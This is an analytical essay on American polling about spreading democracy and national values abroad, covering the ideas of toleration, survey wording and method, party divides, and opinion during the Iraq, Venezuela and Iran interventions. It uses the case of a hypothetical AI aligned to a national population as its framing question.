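# Public support for spreading national values abroad, and what an AI aligned to that public would do

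## What it means for a public to want its values spread

Democracy promotion is any policy meant to make another country more democratic, from aid and election support to sanctions and war. The United States is the country best known for it. American law makes promoting democracy and human rights a principal goal of foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Democracy and Human Rights in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2025). Critics have long objected that the policy imposes American values on other societies. For decades, pollsters have asked citizens what they think of democracy promotion.

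Those answers would matter more if citizens had an AI that did what they wanted. Suppose one country has such an AI, and it could reshape a foreign society with little effort or expense. Another country has different values. Its rulers hold no contested elections, its courts punish blasphemy, and most of its people think this is right. What would the AI do?

An AI is "aligned to a population" if its goals come from what the members of that population want, combined by some stated rule. The choice of population matters a good deal, because people in other countries get no say. No such AI exists today. Companies, rather than any nation's citizens as a whole, choose the aims that they train into current AI systems.

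### Imposing, tolerating and indifference

Imposing means making another society live by one's own values whether or not its people agree. A man who takes a ball away from the children next door because he thinks they should be reading is imposing on them. Tolerating means letting another society keep its own values because its people have a right to them, even if one thinks those values are worse. Being indifferent means having no preference about how another society lives, and so neither spreading values nor objecting when others do.

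*What Toleration Is* (Cohen, 2004) uses ball games to distinguish toleration from indifference. A man with no interest in baseball who walks past a game is indifferent to it. But if someone throws a ball against their own wall and the noise annoys him, he may tolerate it, because he now has something to put up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* describes the same structure, in which a person objects to a practice but has a stronger reason to accept it. It adds that toleration ends when the reasons for rejecting the practice are stronger. For example, a public might tolerate a foreign monarchy but not a foreign massacre.

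Someone who would stop a practice if he could, but can't, is only enduring it. Cohen therefore holds that a person tolerates only what she believes she has the power to prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a minority without power can still be tolerant if it would not suppress others once it gained some. On both accounts, tolerance depends on how people act, or would act, when they can interfere, but citizens answering a poll about a distant country seldom can.

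Ipsos (2026) polled 1,021 American adults in December 2025, and 48 percent said that America should stay out of the affairs of other countries. That answer is hard to interpret because people could choose it for different reasons. One respondent might think Cubans have a right to run Cuba, another might never have thought about Cuba, and a third might want to remake the country but expect the attempt to go badly. An AI acting for the first respondent would leave Cuba alone on principle. The second gives it no instruction either way, and the third would want it to start remaking Cuba as soon as the odds improved. The 48 percent also doesn't measure opposition to spreading values, because the alternative offered was intervening in foreign conflicts to try to bring peace.

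Official statements can be just as ambiguous. In its National Security Strategy of November 2025, the Trump administration wrote that it wants good relations and peaceful commerce with other nations without imposing democratic change that differs widely from their traditions. This could express respect for those traditions or a lack of interest in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026) notes that the same passage makes an exception for pushing "like-minded friends" to uphold shared norms.

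### The means, from example to war

The mildest way to spread values is by example. Many countries voluntarily used the American Bill of Rights as a model for their own constitutions. Broadcasting is more active. During the Cold War, the United States paid for Radio Free Europe to reach listeners in communist countries. Funding democracy assistance goes further still. Congress directed $2.175 billion to it for the 2026 fiscal year, down from $2.9 billion the year before, after the administration had largely dismantled USAID, the agency that had run much of this work.

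Conditions on aid put more pressure on foreign governments. Laws from the 1970s aim to deny American assistance to governments responsible for gross violations of human rights. Sanctions penalise particular people and organisations, and trade controls restrict what a country can buy or sell. Covert action is more forceful still, and it can serve ends other than democracy. The Cold War cases that the Congressional Research Service lists, including Guatemala, Iran and Chile, were attempts to subvert or overthrow elected governments. War is the most forceful means, and its motives are usually mixed. When the United States began its military campaign against Iran in February 2026, President Trump said its objectives included regime change and freedom for the Iranian people.

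Some of these means are compatible with toleration. Cohen gives the case of a man who tries to talk his sister out of an abortion, then stands aside when she leaves for the clinic. He may still be tolerating her choice, because rational persuasion does not count as interference. The political theorist Michael Walzer, in *On Promoting Democracy* (2008), applies a similar idea to foreign politics. He thinks states can never rightly use force to create a democracy in someone else's country, though an army already fighting for another legitimate purpose, such as defeating the Nazis, may stay on for political reconstruction. He gives private individuals much wider rights to interfere, because they do not coerce, they rely on persuasion, and their influence works slowly enough for the people they are persuading to reconsider. The condition about slowness rarely mattered when the persuader was,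 for example, a visiting professor, but an AI that could persuade a whole population within a month would fail it, even without coercing anyone.

Support for one means of spreading values is a poor guide to support for another. In the Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans agreed that the country should provide humanitarian aid abroad, and 39 percent agreed that it should not hesitate to use its military power. Among Republicans, 56 percent wanted America to stay out of other countries' affairs and 67 percent wanted it not to hesitate to use force, so more than a fifth must have given both answers. The pattern is older than the current administration. In *Diplomacy & Restraint*, Hannah and Gray (2020) grouped Americans who had an opinion by their views on diplomacy and on troops abroad. The largest group, 39 percent, favoured more diplomacy and a smaller military role.

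If a survey question about "promoting democracy" doesn't specify the means, respondents have to assume their own. Burrows and Cooper (2021), in *Assumption #4*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, use the phrase for programmes such as aid to civil society, conditional aid and advocacy. They discuss Iraq and Afghanistan as failures of military force. A respondent may be thinking of election observers or of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the recorded answer doesn't show which.

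### Wanting the outcome, paying for it, and taking no for an answer

Even when a survey question specifies how values would be spread, the answer can reflect whether a person wants the other country to change, whether they would make sacrifices to change it, and whether they think its people are entitled to refuse.

Wanting national values to spread is the easiest form of support to express. When the Reagan Institute (2026) asked Americans whether their country has a moral obligation to stand up for human rights and democracy "whenever possible", 81 percent agreed. The question doesn't mention what this would require, and "whenever possible" allows respondents to assume it would be little. *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) reports on a question that did raise costs, and 68 percent judged that the costs of the war with Iran had outweighed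 the benefits. The two results are compatible, and many people would probably give both answers.

To measure whether people would respect another country's refusal to change, pollsters would need a separate question. They would have to tell respondents that most people in that country reject the change, then ask whether to go ahead anyway. Moral questions about war usually concern something else. In the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*, 55 percent of respondents called it morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. That is a judgement about harming Iranians, not about whether they may keep a form of government that Americans dislike.

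### Practical and principled objections

People who oppose spreading values because they think it costs too much or doesn't work have a practical objection. People have a principled objection if they would still oppose it if it were cheap and sure to work.

A citizen's support for a policy of spreading her values abroad can change while the values themselves stay the same. Let V be what she would pay to see the other country change, p the chance that the policy brings the change about, and C her share of the cost. If nothing else matters to her, she supports the policy when p × V is greater than C. Suppose she would pay $100, thinks the chance is one in ten, and expects a cost of $50. The expected benefit is $10, so she opposes the policy. If an AI then raises the chance to nine in ten and cuts the cost to $5, the expected benefit becomes $90 and she supports it.

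For an indifferent citizen V is zero, so she opposes the policy at $50 and at $5 but has no reason to object if it costs nothing. The principled objector may put V as high as anyone, but she requires that the people affected agree, whatever the values of p and C. Today all three of these citizens tell a pollster that their country should stay out. Once the AI has cut the cost to $5, the practical objector supports the policy, but the indifferent citizen still does not want to pay. If the cost falls to nothing, only the principled objector still opposes the policy.

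Groups of roughly equal power may tolerate each other because fighting would do both too much harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, between Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire. Philosophers have worried that this kind of toleration is unstable, since a group that becomes much stronger may no longer see any reason to be tolerant.

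Some of the reasons people give are hard to classify as practical or principled. CFR's *Americans Actually Support U.S. Global Leadership*, an account of what the Council on Foreign Relations heard from groups of Americans, describes strong support for a foreign policy rooted in values such as democracy, but also doubts about telling others how to govern themselves. College students cited failed military interventions and the erosion of democracy at home. The failed interventions are a practical objection. The erosion of democracy at home counts as a principled one under the definition, because lower costs would not remove it. Yet a student who would go back to telling other countries how to govern themselves once American democracy recovered has not granted foreigners any right to refuse. In 2020, Hannah and Gray found a related argument among people who did not want to intervene against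 human rights abuses overseas, which was that America should first deal with its own abuses, such as mass incarceration. That argument assumes attention and money are scarce, so it is much weaker if an AI can work on both problems at once.

### What polls and experiments can show

A poll asks a sample of people questions and uses their answers to estimate how the whole population would answer. Polling firms choose their samples in different ways. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly selected postal addresses, lends a tablet to people without internet access, and weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, income and other traits. Its margin of error was 3.3 percentage points for all adults and 6.2 for Republicans alone. YouGov draws on more than a million volunteers. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Methodology and Acknowledgements* (2026) explains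 that YouGov selected 1,000 of them who matched census benchmarks for a 2026 survey. This approach depends on volunteers resembling non-volunteers of the same age, sex, race and education.

Wording can matter more than sampling error. In YouGov's *Isolationism is minority opinion in United States* (2025), a poll from three weeks before the Ipsos one, only 29 percent of Americans said to stay out of "world affairs" when the alternative was taking an active part in them. The two firms sample differently, so wording may not explain the whole gap between YouGov's 29 percent and Ipsos's 48, but "the affairs of other countries" sounds more like meddling than "world affairs" does. Whether a poll offers "not sure" from the start can also shift results. A poll can show how many people accept a given sentence at a given time, but it is much weaker evidence of why they accept it.

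Survey experiments can help explain why people support or oppose spreading their values. Researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question, so a difference in the answers shows the effect of what was changed. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe an experiment that asked some respondents about admitting more low-skilled immigrants and others about admitting more high-skilled ones, changing only that word. The same design could separate practical from principled objections. Researchers could tell half the sample that a mission would be cheap and certain to succeed, then measure how much lower opposition is in that half.

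But changing one detail often changes others too. In another immigration study, researchers varied an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, and could not tell which of these had changed people's opinions, or whether readers had inferred something about education or religion. Likewise, people who read that a target country is a dictatorship may assume that it is poor, hostile or easy to defeat.

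A conjoint experiment deals with this by varying many of a case's features at once and estimating the effect of each. Hainmueller and colleagues showed respondents five pairs of imaginary immigrants who differed at random in nine respects, including education, profession, language skills and country of origin. For each pair, respondents chose one person to admit and then rated both from one to seven. The researchers ruled out a few implausible combinations, such as a doctor with no college education. The main result is the average marginal component effect, which is how much more often people choose a profile when one feature changes, averaged over everything else that varies. If respondents picked 58 percent of the military missions that had United Nations approval and 46 percent of those without it (invented figures), the effect of approval would be 12 points. No one has to see every combination;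 a companion experiment on presidential candidates allowed for 186,624 possible profiles, and each respondent saw twelve.

People may not act as their survey answers suggest. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared survey answers with the results of Swiss referendums on individual citizenship applications. Estimates from paired conjoint designs were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. That is encouraging for questions about familiar choices, but no electorate has ever voted on an intervention that costs nothing and cannot fail, so answers about one depend on how well respondents can imagine it.

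## What Americans say when asked about promoting democracy

Polls on democracy promotion can produce very different results depending on the answers they offer. In February 2026, 36 percent of Americans rated helping other countries build democracies a very important goal, according to Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026). In the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), 83 percent agreed that the country has a moral obligation to stand up for human rights and democracy. The two questions offered different answer choices, and most of the gap between the results closes when one compares similar answers.

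### Democracy on a list of goals

Gallup reads out a list of possible foreign policy goals in random order and asks whether each should be very important, somewhat important, not too important or not important at all. The February 2026 list had eleven goals. Preventing international terrorism came first, with 83 percent calling it very important, followed by stopping the spread of nuclear weapons (80 percent) and securing energy supplies (76 percent). Promoting and defending human rights in other countries was very important to 55 percent. Building democracies ranked above only economic development in other countries (31 percent). Gallup did the interviews after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and before the strikes on Iran began.

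The democracy question goes back to 2001. Gallup (2025) reports the earlier results alongside those of a telephone poll of 1,004 adults, which had a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The table shows percentages of all adults.

| February of | Building democracies: very important | Building democracies: very or somewhat important | Human rights: very important | Preventing terrorism: very important |
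|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 32 | 78 | 51 | not asked |
| 2003 | 29 | 75 | 50 | 87 |
| 2005 | 31 | 70 | 52 | 82 |
| 2008 | 24 | 67 | 49 | 82 |
| 2013 | 31 | 73 | 52 | 88 |
| 2017 | 29 | 72 | 53 | 85 |
| 2025 | 32 | 73 | 48 | 84 |
| 2026 | 36 | a majority | 55 | 83 |

American opinion on promoting democracy has changed little in 25 years. Support was lowest in 2008, almost five years into the Iraq war, when 10 percent called the goal "not important at all," double the 2001 figure. Support was highest in 2026, but the rise from 32 to 36 percent is small enough to be chance. The seven-point rise for human rights is statistically significant.

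Gallup also changed its wording of the goal, from "building democracy in other countries", used until 2008, to "helping other countries build democracies", used from 2013. The newer version suggests that the other country wants a democracy and is doing most of the building, so it sounds less like imposing one. Support rose from 24 percent in 2008 to 31 percent in 2013, but nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the new wording.

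The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks a more demanding question: should each long-range goal have top priority, some priority or none? In 2018, 17 percent of Americans gave top priority to promoting democracy in other nations. *Americans put low priority on promoting democracy abroad* (Pew Research Center, 2021) reported 20 percent in a February 2021 survey of 2,596 adults, which put it last of 20 goals. *What Are Americans’ Top Foreign Policy Priorities?* (Poushter and Clancy, 2024) reported 18 percent in April 2024, when promoting democracy tied with aiding refugees at the bottom of a list of 22 goals.

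Most Americans don't reject promoting democracy, even though it ranks last among the goals. In 2024, 52 percent gave it some priority, in addition to those who gave it top priority, and 28 percent gave it none. Neither Gallup nor Pew asks respondents to rank the goals. A respondent could give every goal top priority, and the ranking comes from comparing the totals.

In a December 2025 Ipsos poll that made people choose, 46 percent said that American foreign policy should focus on "enriching America and Americans", and 32 percent preferred promoting democracy and human rights in other countries. In 2017 the two options were almost level, at 41 and 42 percent. This looks like a clear decline in support for promoting democracy and human rights, though part of it may come from how people took the survey. The share answering "don't know" rose on every question that Ipsos repeated from 2017, including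 unrelated ones about trade and economic power.

### Agreeing that America has a duty

In May and June 2025, the Reagan Institute asked 1,257 adults whether they agreed that the United States has a "moral obligation to stand up for human rights and democracy whenever possible". Half agreed strongly and another third agreed somewhat. Agreement had been 77 percent in 2024 and 74 percent in 2023, when the statement said only that the country "should" stand up for these things.

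Pew's question about foreign aid is more concrete. *Majorities of Americans Support Several* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, after the Trump administration had ended most USAID programmes. Pew asked whether the United States should give aid for each of six purposes. Sixty-one percent favoured aid to strengthen democracy in other countries, close to the 63 percent who favoured aid for economic development. Eighty-three percent favoured aid for medicine, and 39 percent favoured support and weapons for foreign militaries.

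Third Way, a centre-left advocacy group that advises Democrats, commissioned a poll of 1,000 registered voters in May 2026. *Calm in Crisis, Clear in Purpose* (Sagatelova and Guha 2026), the group's account of the results, reports that 56 percent called promoting democracy and American values, including human rights, an extremely or very important priority. That is 20 points above Gallup's figure for building democracies, but only one point above its figure for human rights. Because the Third Way question combined these goals, a voter who cared only about human rights could have rated the combination as important.

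In YouGov's *Foreign Policy* (2026), a poll of 1,107 U.S. citizens in early March, 56 percent said that the United States has a responsibility to "actively promote democracy around the world" and 44 percent said that it does not. Those answers add up to 100 percent, so no one was recorded as unsure, yet 26 percent in the same poll were not sure whether the country should take an active part in world affairs at all. Some of the 56 percent probably had no firm view and picked the more agreeable answer.

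People can accept a duty to promote democracy without finding it compelling. The Center for American Progress (2019), a liberal think tank, held focus groups with voters in Atlanta and Detroit. Phrases that foreign policy experts use, such as "promoting democracy", "uniformly fell flat". Several participants wondered why the United States had no plan for economic success like the one they thought China had.

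### Where the gap comes from

The 2025 polls are the best ones to compare because Gallup and the Reagan Institute did them less than four months apart. Gallup found that 32 percent called building democracies very important, and 73 percent called it very or somewhat important. The 73 percent is the nearest equivalent to the Reagan Institute's 83 percent, which includes people who agreed only "somewhat". Using it instead of the 32 percent reduces the gap between the polls from 51 points to 10.

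The Reagan Institute's statement also mentioned human rights, which are more popular than democracy. In Gallup's poll, 81 percent called promoting human rights very or somewhat important. That leaves a gap of 2 points, well within the margin of error. The results can therefore be reconciled without assuming that anyone changed their mind, although the polls differed in other ways too, so these two differences may not have caused the original gap.

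Support is much lower in all of these polls if one counts only the strongest answers. Half of Americans agreed strongly with the Reagan Institute's statement, a third gave Gallup's top answer on democracy, and fewer than a fifth gave Pew's. In June 2023 the Reagan Institute asked how important it was to assist people advocating freedom, democracy and human rights in six countries. Between 67 percent (for Russia) and 74 percent (for Cuba) called it at least somewhat important, but no more than 15 percent called it extremely important for any country.

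#### Rights and democracy

Human rights have ranked above democracy in every Gallup poll since 2001, usually by about 20 points. Support for the two goals also differs by age. In 2025, 23 percent of adults under 35 called building democracies very important, compared with 38 percent of those aged 55 and over. For human rights, the figures were 55 percent of the younger group and 42 percent of the older one. Poushter and Clancy also found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to give human rights top priority.

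None of these polls asked people why they prefer promoting human rights to promoting democracy. One possible reason is that "human rights" brings to mind a government torturing a prisoner, who certainly wants it to stop, while "building democracies" brings to mind a new system of government that the population may or may not want, and perhaps Iraq and Afghanistan. If so, the lower support for promoting democracy could come partly from doubts about imposing a system on other people, or equally from doubts about whether nation-building works.

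The level of support for promoting human rights is uncertain. In Gallup's 2025 telephone poll, 48 percent called the goal very important. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans' Goals for US Foreign Policy* (2024) reports that about a third did so in an online survey of 2,106 adults that year. People may give more generous answers to an interviewer. Poushter and Clancy advise caution in comparing Pew's telephone and online results.

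#### Cost

The question about a moral obligation "whenever possible" didn't mention cost, but a later question in the same 2025 Reagan Institute survey did. In response, 57 percent said that funding programmes to advance freedom and democracy abroad benefits the United States, while 32 percent said it is "not worth the expense". But when the survey then asked about actual cuts, 45 percent supported cutting the National Endowment for Democracy, which uses money from Congress to support democratic groups abroad, and only 36 percent opposed it.

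Support fell from 83 percent for the principle to 57 percent for spending in general and 36 percent for protecting one organisation, the endowment. Cost probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Many people have never heard of the endowment, and 19 percent gave no opinion on it. The question also described the cuts as recent, which would have reminded people who made them.

Americans prefer to spend money at home. In the Reagan Institute's 2023 survey, 48 percent favoured spending more on promoting freedom abroad, compared with 82 percent each for education and Social Security. Military force has even less support. In the YouGov poll, 25 percent said promoting democracy always or usually justifies military intervention, less than half the share who said the country has a responsibility to promote it.

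#### Agreeing with both sides

In 2025, 57 percent of respondents agreed that the United States is "better served by withdrawing from international affairs" and focusing on problems at home. Since 83 percent of the same sample accepted a moral obligation abroad, at least 40 percent must have agreed with both statements.

Some of this is probably acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one hears. A question with two opposing options avoids the problem, which may be one reason Ipsos found so much less support. But the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. A person can think that her country owes something to people living under dictators and also that it has spent too much effort abroad.

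#### One respondent, several answers

Suppose a woman would spend $35 of every $100 in foreign policy money on preventing terrorism, $35 on protecting American jobs, $20 on human rights abroad and $10 on democracy abroad. (The figures are invented.) When the Reagan Institute asks, she agrees that the country has a moral obligation to stand up for human rights and democracy, because she thinks both deserve some money. She tells Gallup that preventing terrorism is very important and that building democracies is somewhat important. She tells Pew that promoting democracy should get "some priority". When Ipsos makes her choose between enriching America and promoting democracy and human rights, she picks enriching America, because she would spend $35 on jobs and $30 on the other two together.

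A person can consistently want the country to stand up for democracy without wanting democracy promotion to be a major focus of foreign policy, and many Americans hold both views. In the 2023 survey, 73 percent agreed that the country should stand up for human rights and democracy, but only 29 percent wanted promoting freedom and democracy in authoritarian countries to be a major focus of foreign policy. Even if everyone in the 29 percent also agreed with the first statement, another 44 percent of the sample agreed with it but did not want that focus.

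Her low ranking of democracy reflects a limited budget, so it would not stop an AI that could spread democracy for one dollar.

Another person could give the same answers for different reasons. Wike (2026), in *American Public Opinion on Foreign Policy*, describes young adults in Pew focus groups who felt a moral obligation to help overseas but distrusted how their government uses power. Like the college students in CFR's groups, they wanted their own country to change before it told others what to do.

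### Changing dictatorships or staying out

In older polls that addressed interference more directly, The New York Times and CBS News asked whether the United States should "try to change a dictatorship to a democracy where it can" or "stay out of other countries' affairs". In 2004, 27 percent wanted to try and 59 percent wanted to stay out. By March 2007, with the Iraq war going badly, the figures were 15 and 69 percent. Both results come from *US public's support for 'regime change' operations falls to 15%* (2007), an article in Green Left, an Australian socialist newspaper that opposed such operations.

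RealClear Opinion Research offered nearly the same choice to 1,000 voters in March 2026, during the war with Iran. *The Long Decline of Support for U.S. Intervention* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 24 percent chose getting involved and 56 percent chose staying out. Despite the article's title, support for getting involved was higher than in 2007 and close to its 2004 level. Three polls over 22 years, the last limited to voters, are too few to establish a trend.

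The same RealClear poll shows how much wording can change the answer. On another question, about whether the United States should intervene to turn a dictatorship into a democracy, 37 percent said yes if it had strong allies, 17 percent said yes even without them, and 35 percent said no. Total support was 54 percent, more than double the 24 percent on the earlier question. The question with more support offered two ways to say yes and one to say no. It also introduced allies, who would share the burden and might make the intervention seem more legitimate, and it left out the phrase about other countries' affairs.

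Support was even higher when the dictator was killing large numbers of people. In that case 71 percent would intervene, with or without allies, and 17 percent would not. Many Americans who would tolerate a dictatorship evidently would not tolerate mass killing. Some of them might only want to stop the killing and not mind what kind of government follows.

Agreement was highest, at 74 percent, when RealClear showed voters, without attribution, John F. Kennedy's line that the United States shall "pay any price, bear any burden" to assure the success of liberty. If every voter answered both questions, at least 30 percent agreed with this line and also wanted to stay out of other countries' affairs. The line accepts unlimited sacrifice, so the omission of sacrifice cannot be the only reason people agree with such statements. Voters may have been approving of an ideal, or of Kennedy's wording,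 without thinking of a specific sacrifice.

None of these versions included what the people living under the dictatorship wanted, so respondents could again have preferred staying out for either practical or principled reasons.

### The party divide

Democrats have usually been more likely than Republicans to support promoting democracy and human rights, but in two polls from March 2026 Republicans were more likely to support it. The table gives percentages for each party, and the Pew figures include independents who lean towards that party.

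| Answer | Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US should stand up for human rights and democracy | Reagan Institute | June 2023 | 84 | 67 |
| Promoting freedom and democracy should be a major focus | Reagan Institute | June 2023 | 36 | 24 |
| Promoting democracy should be a top priority | Poushter and Clancy | April 2024 | 23 | 14 |
| Helping build democracies is very important | Gallup | February 2025 | 47 | 21 |
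| The US should give aid to strengthen democracy | Wike and colleagues | March 2025 | 77 | 45 |
| Promote democracy and human rights rather than enrich America | Ipsos | December 2025 | 52 | 16 |
| The US has a responsibility to promote democracy | YouGov | March 2026 | 53 | 68 |
| The US should get involved in changing dictatorships | Draeger | March 2026 | 16 | 35 |

The gap between the parties depends on how strong a commitment the question measures. In Gallup's 2025 poll, Democrats and Republicans were 26 points apart on whether building democracies is very important. Including those who called it somewhat important narrows the gap to 17 points, with Democrats at 84 percent and Republicans at 67. But when Ipsos asked people to choose between promoting democracy and enriching America, only 16 percent of Republicans chose democracy, while 67 percent chose enrichment.

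Pew found the same 9-point party gap on promoting democracy in 2021 and 2024, but the parties have moved apart on human rights. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that Democrats were historically only slightly more likely than Republicans to call human rights a very important goal, and that the gap grew dramatically under the first Trump administration. By 2024, close to half of Democrats and two in ten Republicans called it very important. Democrats, not Republicans, had become more likely to give that answer over the previous decade.

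Attitudes to foreign aid changed in a similar way. In 2009, 58 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told Gallup that the country was spending too much on it. In 2026, 61 percent of Republicans still thought so, but 58 percent of Democrats said it was spending too little. Gallup suggests that the Democrats may have been reacting to Trump's cuts.

The reversal in March 2026 may have a similar cause. YouGov interviewed people about a week after a Republican president went to war with Iran, and RealClear did so later that month. In the YouGov poll, 68 percent of Republicans said American policy always or usually promotes democracy, compared with 41 percent of Democrats. Democrats who took "promoting democracy" to mean Trump's actions in Iran had a reason to say no.

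The wording may also matter. A question about changing a dictatorship into a democracy suggests regime change, and Republicans are more willing to use force, whereas most of the questions that drew more support from Democrats mentioned aid, human rights or general goals. In February 2026, before the strikes on Iran, Democrats were still more than twice as likely as Republicans to tell Gallup that building democracies was very important. Both the wording and the news had changed by the March polls. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to ask both versions in the same month, once under a Republican president and once under a Democratic one.

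## American opinion during real interventions, from Iraq to Venezuela and Iran

In January 2003, two months before the United States invaded Iraq, 68 percent of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Yet in the 2004 New York Times and CBS News poll, only 27 percent wanted the United States to try to turn dictatorships into democracies. Many people had supported the invasion for reasons that had little to do with Iraq's form of government. The same is largely true of American support for removing Venezuela's president and attacking Iran in 2026.

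### Iraq

The 68 percent comes from Pew Research Center's *Public Wants Proof of Iraqi Weapons Programs* (2003). Pew also asked whether people would support the war in various circumstances.

| Circumstance | Support for using force (%) |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 68 |
| Inspectors find that Iraq is hiding weapons of mass destruction | 76 |
| Inspectors find that Iraq could make such weapons but has none | 46 |
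| American forces suffer thousands of casualties | 43 |
| Inspectors find no weapons programme | about 30 |
| Major allies do not take part | 26 |
| Thousands of casualties and no major allies | 21 |

Saddam was a dictator in every row of this table, yet support for an invasion fell by more than half when inspectors found nothing. For many Americans, then, his dictatorship alone did not justify an invasion. Pew Research Center's *Public Struggles with Possible War in Iraq* (2003) estimated that between a quarter and a third of the public supported force without conditions.

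Many Americans thought the main condition was already met. In October 2002, 65 percent said Saddam was close to having nuclear weapons and another 14 percent said he already had them, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs* (2023). Two-thirds believed he had helped the September 11 terrorists. Both beliefs were false. Bush administration officials had encouraged the first by asserting it directly and the second mostly by hinting at it.

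Most Americans supported removing Saddam by force before Bush became president. In February 1999, 74 percent told Gallup they would back it, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War*. Pew Research Center found 73 percent support in January 2002, before Bush began to make the case for war, and support did not rise during the year of official argument that followed. The argument may have kept support from falling further. After Bush's State of the Union address and Secretary of State Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations in early 2003, Pew found that 53 percent thought Bush had explained the reasons for war clearly, up from 42 percent in January.

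Support rose a little with the quick victory, to 74 percent in May 2003, then fell as the insurgency grew and nobody found the weapons. A year after the invasion, 55 percent still thought it had been the right decision, according to Stars and Stripes' *Americans divided over wisdom of invading Iraq in 2003, poll finds*. *Americans and Iraq on the Eve of the Presidential Election* (2004) reported an October poll in which three in four said the country should not have gone to war if Iraq had no such weapons and gave al Qaeda no substantial support. Only a bare majority called the war the wrong decision, so many of the others presumably still believed that Iraq had the weapons or a link to al Qaeda.

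By 2005 Bush was presenting the Iraq war as part of a campaign to end tyranny. The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *Americans on Promoting Democracy* (2005) reports that 74 percent of Americans, including 60 percent of Republicans, said overthrowing an authoritarian government and establishing a democracy was not by itself a good enough reason for the war. Seventy-two percent said Iraq had made them feel worse about using force to bring about democracy.

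One question in the same survey came unusually close to testing whether Americans would let another country keep values they disliked. The pollsters told respondents that Iraqis would soon vote on a constitution that made Islamic law a main source of legislation, and that some people feared for women's rights. If Iraqis approved it, 64 percent wanted the United States to accept it, and 23 percent wanted to threaten to withdraw support unless Iraq changed it. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. This could reflect tolerance, but 57 percent also wanted to start bringing troops home once the constitution passed, and accepting it was the fastest way to do that.

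Later progress in Iraq did not restore support for the decision to go to war. After Bush sent more troops in 2007, violence fell, and the share of Americans who thought the war was going well rose 18 points between February and November, to 48 percent. Yet in February 2008, 54 percent called the original decision wrong, up from 49 percent a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward the War in Iraq* (2008). A person could hold both views without contradiction, since the progress in 2007 did not change the fact that many people had died and the weapons cited as a reason for war had not been found.

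### Venezuela

American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to the United States to face drug charges. Public support for using the military to overthrow him nearly doubled within weeks but did not reach a majority. *Initially Opposed, U.S. Action Gained Support After Maduro Capture* (Draeger, 2026) reports that two weeks before the raid, 22 percent of Americans supported using the military to overthrow him and 52 percent opposed it. Support was 33 percent in a poll that YouGov (2026) had just begun when President Trump announced the raid. By the following week, YouGov (2026) found 40 percent in support and 45 percent opposed. Pew Research Center's *Americans are divided on next steps for U.S. in Venezuela* (2026) reports that later that month, 39 percent approved of using force to remove Maduro and 40 percent disapproved.

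Success probably explains part of the rise. Someone who had opposed the operation because she expected a long war could change her mind when it was over in a night. CBS News' *Actions in Venezuela divide Americans* reports that people who expected limited further American involvement were more likely to approve than those who expected a lot. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted in the two days after the raid, 72 percent worried that the United States would become too involved, and only 33 percent approved of the strike (Reuters, 2026).

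Americans again gave little support to using force for democracy. In YouGov's *U.S. Intervention in Venezuela* (2026), 44 percent said that preventing terrorism always or usually justifies military intervention. The figure was 35 percent for preventing drug trafficking, 31 percent for removing corrupt leaders, 21 percent for promoting democratic governance and 17 percent for gaining access to oil. When asked about the administration's major reasons for acting, 53 percent named oil and 18 percent named democracy. In the CBS poll, people who thought the operation was largely about drugs, gangs and terrorists tended to approve of it, while those who thought it was about oil and American power tended not to. The link could run in either direction, because people who already trust a president are likely to attribute better motives to him.

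Few Americans wanted the United States to govern Venezuela. Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country, but only 15 percent agreed that it should do so for the next few years. Seventy-eight percent said the Venezuelan people should choose their president, and 6 percent said the American government should. At least 18 percent of the sample must therefore have both supported overthrowing Maduro and wanted Venezuelans to choose his successor.

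That looks like respect for another people's right to decide, but no pollster asked whether Venezuelans should still decide if they would choose another leader like Maduro. Respondents could easily assume that Venezuelans wanted what they themselves wanted. When YouGov asked what should happen next, 48 percent chose a new election and another 20 percent wanted to swear in the opposition leaders who claimed to have won the last one.

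### Iran

Americans were wary of war with Iran before it began. Navigator, a progressive polling project, surveyed registered voters a week before the first strikes. *Americans Don't Want Regime Change Wars* (Toufanian 2026) reports that 77 percent wanted caution about using force abroad, "especially when it comes to regime change wars", and a focus on priorities at home. That statement combined two popular ideas, so the 77 percent figure probably overstates opposition to regime change alone. The paper also reports that 28 percent said the country should be willing to use its military power, including to topple dictators. The two figures add up to 105 percent, so they can't both come from an either-or choice. Navigator's more specific question about striking Iran is easier to interpret, with 34 percent in support and 48 percent opposed.

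American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In YouGov's *Iran* (2026), a poll from the first days of the war, 41 percent supported attacking Iran and 43 percent opposed it. A week earlier, YouGov (2026) had found 27 percent in favour and 49 percent against. Support for overthrowing the government by force barely changed, from 29 percent just before the attack to 32 percent just after, while opposition rose from 39 to 45 percent (YouGov, 2026).

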